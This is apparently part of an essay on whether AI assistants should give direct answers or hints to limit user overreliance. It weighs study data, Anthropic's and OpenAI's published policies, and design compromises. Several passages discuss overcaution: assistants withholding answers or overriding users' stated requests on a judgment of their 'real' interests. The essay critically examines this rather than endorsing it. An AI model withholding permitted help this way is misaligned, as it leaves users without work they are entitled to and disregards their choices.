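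Growing use of AI may already be having some effect of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. Overreliance incidents rose in number between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, but remained a steady share of all incidents. The reports cover many kinds of AI besides chatbots, and they don't show what share of uses involve overreliance.

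When errors are subtle, users catch fewer of them, which leaves more room for guidance to help. But guidance can't help users who lack the knowledge to recognise the error, so subtle errors don't necessarily strengthen the case for it.

When a mistake would be serious, a decision deserves checking even if the assistant is almost always right. If following a wrong drug dose is 100 times worse than delaying a right one, the break-even in the example is about 0.997. But withholding the answer is only one way to encourage checking. A pharmacist can also check the dose against the patient's records with the AI's answer in view.

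### Should assistants protect people's skills?

Researchers who want assistants to support people's long-term competence care about more than immediate accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues compare chatbots with calculators. Someone who relies on a calculator may get slower at mental arithmetic, but the skill is narrow, the tool is highly reliable, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models could weaken writing, judgment and critical reasoning all at once. People need those abilities to evaluate information, including the models' output, and the models are not yet reliable enough across all these areas for people to do without those abilities.

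The point about reliability weakens as models improve. An accountant who uses a nearly flawless assistant for tax calculations may be much like someone using a calculator. The concern about broad abilities depends less on error rates, since a person may want to be able to follow an argument or form a political opinion even if a machine could do it better.

Koon adds that people can use good performance on a narrow measure to justify handing over more of a decision than the measure covers. Over time, they may forget what the measure left out, and even lose the ability to notice that something is missing. The diagnosis study, for instance, scored whether the AI named the right disease. But a 90-year-old patient may care more about whether treatment is worth the side effects, and a physician who has stopped reasoning through cases may be less ready to raise that question.

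One objection to holding back answers is that people ask for help with many things they don't want to learn. Someone who needs one spreadsheet formula for a club's accounts gains little from a lesson. Designers who make an assistant teach anyway also put their own view of which skills are worth learning above the user's. People who want assistants to build users' skills can reply that what users ask for in the moment is a poor guide to what they want overall. The chess players, for example, kept using a button that many of them knew was bad for them.

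That reply is convincing for people who have set out to learn something, but much less so for the club treasurer, who may never need the formula again.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't want its Claude models to foster excessive reliance on themselves when this isn't in a person's interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has expressed a wish to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them.

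Under this policy, a direct answer is usually the starting point. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and count excessive caution as a real risk, like harmful or dishonest behaviour. They also warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces changes to the company's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Taken alone, that value could support a tutor that makes every user work out the answer themselves.

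But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as possible regret over sending an angry email, and help the user reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. By the same reasoning, a model asked to write a job application could mention that the interviewer may ask about its contents, but it shouldn't decide that the applicant needs practice and supply only an outline.

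The policies could lead to different behaviour when someone pastes in "Question 4b (3 marks)" with no other comment. Claude might reasonably infer that the person is a student who would be better off with a hint, while under the Model Spec passage the assistant would seemingly mention the benefit of trying first and then do what the student asks. The difference may be small, since Askell and colleagues also tell Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want.

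Both policies depend on what a person would endorse on reflection, which nobody can observe. An assistant receives a request for code but can't tell whether the programmer will later fail a job interview because they never learned to write it themselves. People may also endorse their reliance only because they haven't noticed the skills they are losing. The companies have a commercial interest in users coming back, which may bias them toward concluding that users want direct answers.

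One argument for the policies is that an assistant that misjudges people's deeper interests would do so across millions of conversations, and the people it frustrated could switch to another chatbot. Another is that an assistant can give people information they lack without holding back the answer. For example, it can tell a programmer who has asked for similar code ten times that it could teach them the pattern instead.

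Both policies allow the default to vary by product. Askell and colleagues write that businesses building on Claude can restrict what it does, so a school's tutor could refuse to give solutions. OpenAI also lets developers direct their own applications within limits it sets. Refusing to give solutions may be reasonable in a maths class even if it would be paternalistic in a general chatbot.

Both companies acknowledge, though, that their models may fall short of the intentions in these documents. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng in *OpenAI Restructures Its AI Model Guide* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to help much with hard cases. One hard case is a student who wants to learn but has an assignment due in an hour.

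### Between a direct answer and a hint

One compromise is to give the answer after the user has made an attempt. Users who fail to complete the steps then still get the answer. The attempt also shows what the user got wrong, so the assistant can concentrate on that, or just confirm the attempt if it is right. The maths tutor Numi similarly used mistakes as its cue.

People who have to answer before seeing the AI's advice may cling to their first answer. In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right (RLR) and kept their own answer in 80% of those where they were right (RSR). At those rates, if the AI is right in 90% of disagreements (a = 0.9), people would be right in only 39% of them, compared with 90% if they always followed the AI. A compulsory first attempt therefore makes more sense for practice problems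 than for urgent decisions with a highly accurate assistant.

Another option is to guide users only when the model's confidence is low. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a related design that explains alternative answers when confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. In an invented example, a user and an assistant disagree 1,000 times, and the assistant is right 900 times. It marks 200 of its answers as uncertain, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Guidance has the same effects as before.

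| When the assistant gives guidance | Extra errors rejected | Good advice lost | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every disagreement | 15 | 45 | −30 |
| Only the 200 uncertain answers | 10.5 | 6.5 | +4 |

Selective guidance works here because a is 0.65 among the uncertain answers, compared with 0.9 overall. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that such differences can be large. Judging from the accuracy of people working alone, the AI was right only about 41% of the time when it disagreed with them on the sentences it was least confident about.

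But selective guidance doesn't help users catch the mistakes an assistant makes confidently. In the invented example, 30 wrong answers remain unmarked. If users take the absence of a hint as a sign that an answer is safe, and accept five more of those errors than they otherwise would, the gain of four right answers becomes a loss of one. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that uncertainty is harder to measure reliably in language models than in earlier predictive systems, a problem that Xu and colleagues encountered on science questions.

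Users could instead tell the assistant what they want. Koon argues that tools should be "directable", so that people decide where, when and how AI contributes to their thinking. This can conflict with Koon's other recommendation, that people should draw their own conclusions, because some users will ask the assistant to draw conclusions for them. Users who state their goal at least make that choice explicit.

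Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, mainly to think about misuse, but the exercise also helps here. Suppose 900 of them just need some code and 100 want to learn. If guidance takes each of the 900 an extra five minutes and is worth 30 minutes to each learner, making it the default loses 4,500 minutes and gains 3,000. Asking everyone for their goal might take ten seconds each, or about 167 minutes in total. Even if only half the learners then chose guidance, they would gain 1,500 minutes.

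Asking users every time whether they want hints or the answer would soon annoy them, so an assistant might ask once and remember. The new Model Spec covers how to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz reports that it tells models not to overgeneralise from them or let them override the details of a request. For example, someone learning Spanish may want hints during a lesson but a plain translation at a pharmacy.

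Learners who state a goal will still be tempted to take the answer. They could commit themselves in advance, for example by setting the assistant to reveal solutions only after two attempts and having any change to that setting take effect the next day. The chess players who wanted training with "no tips" might have welcomed a setting like this if it let them keep the alerts.
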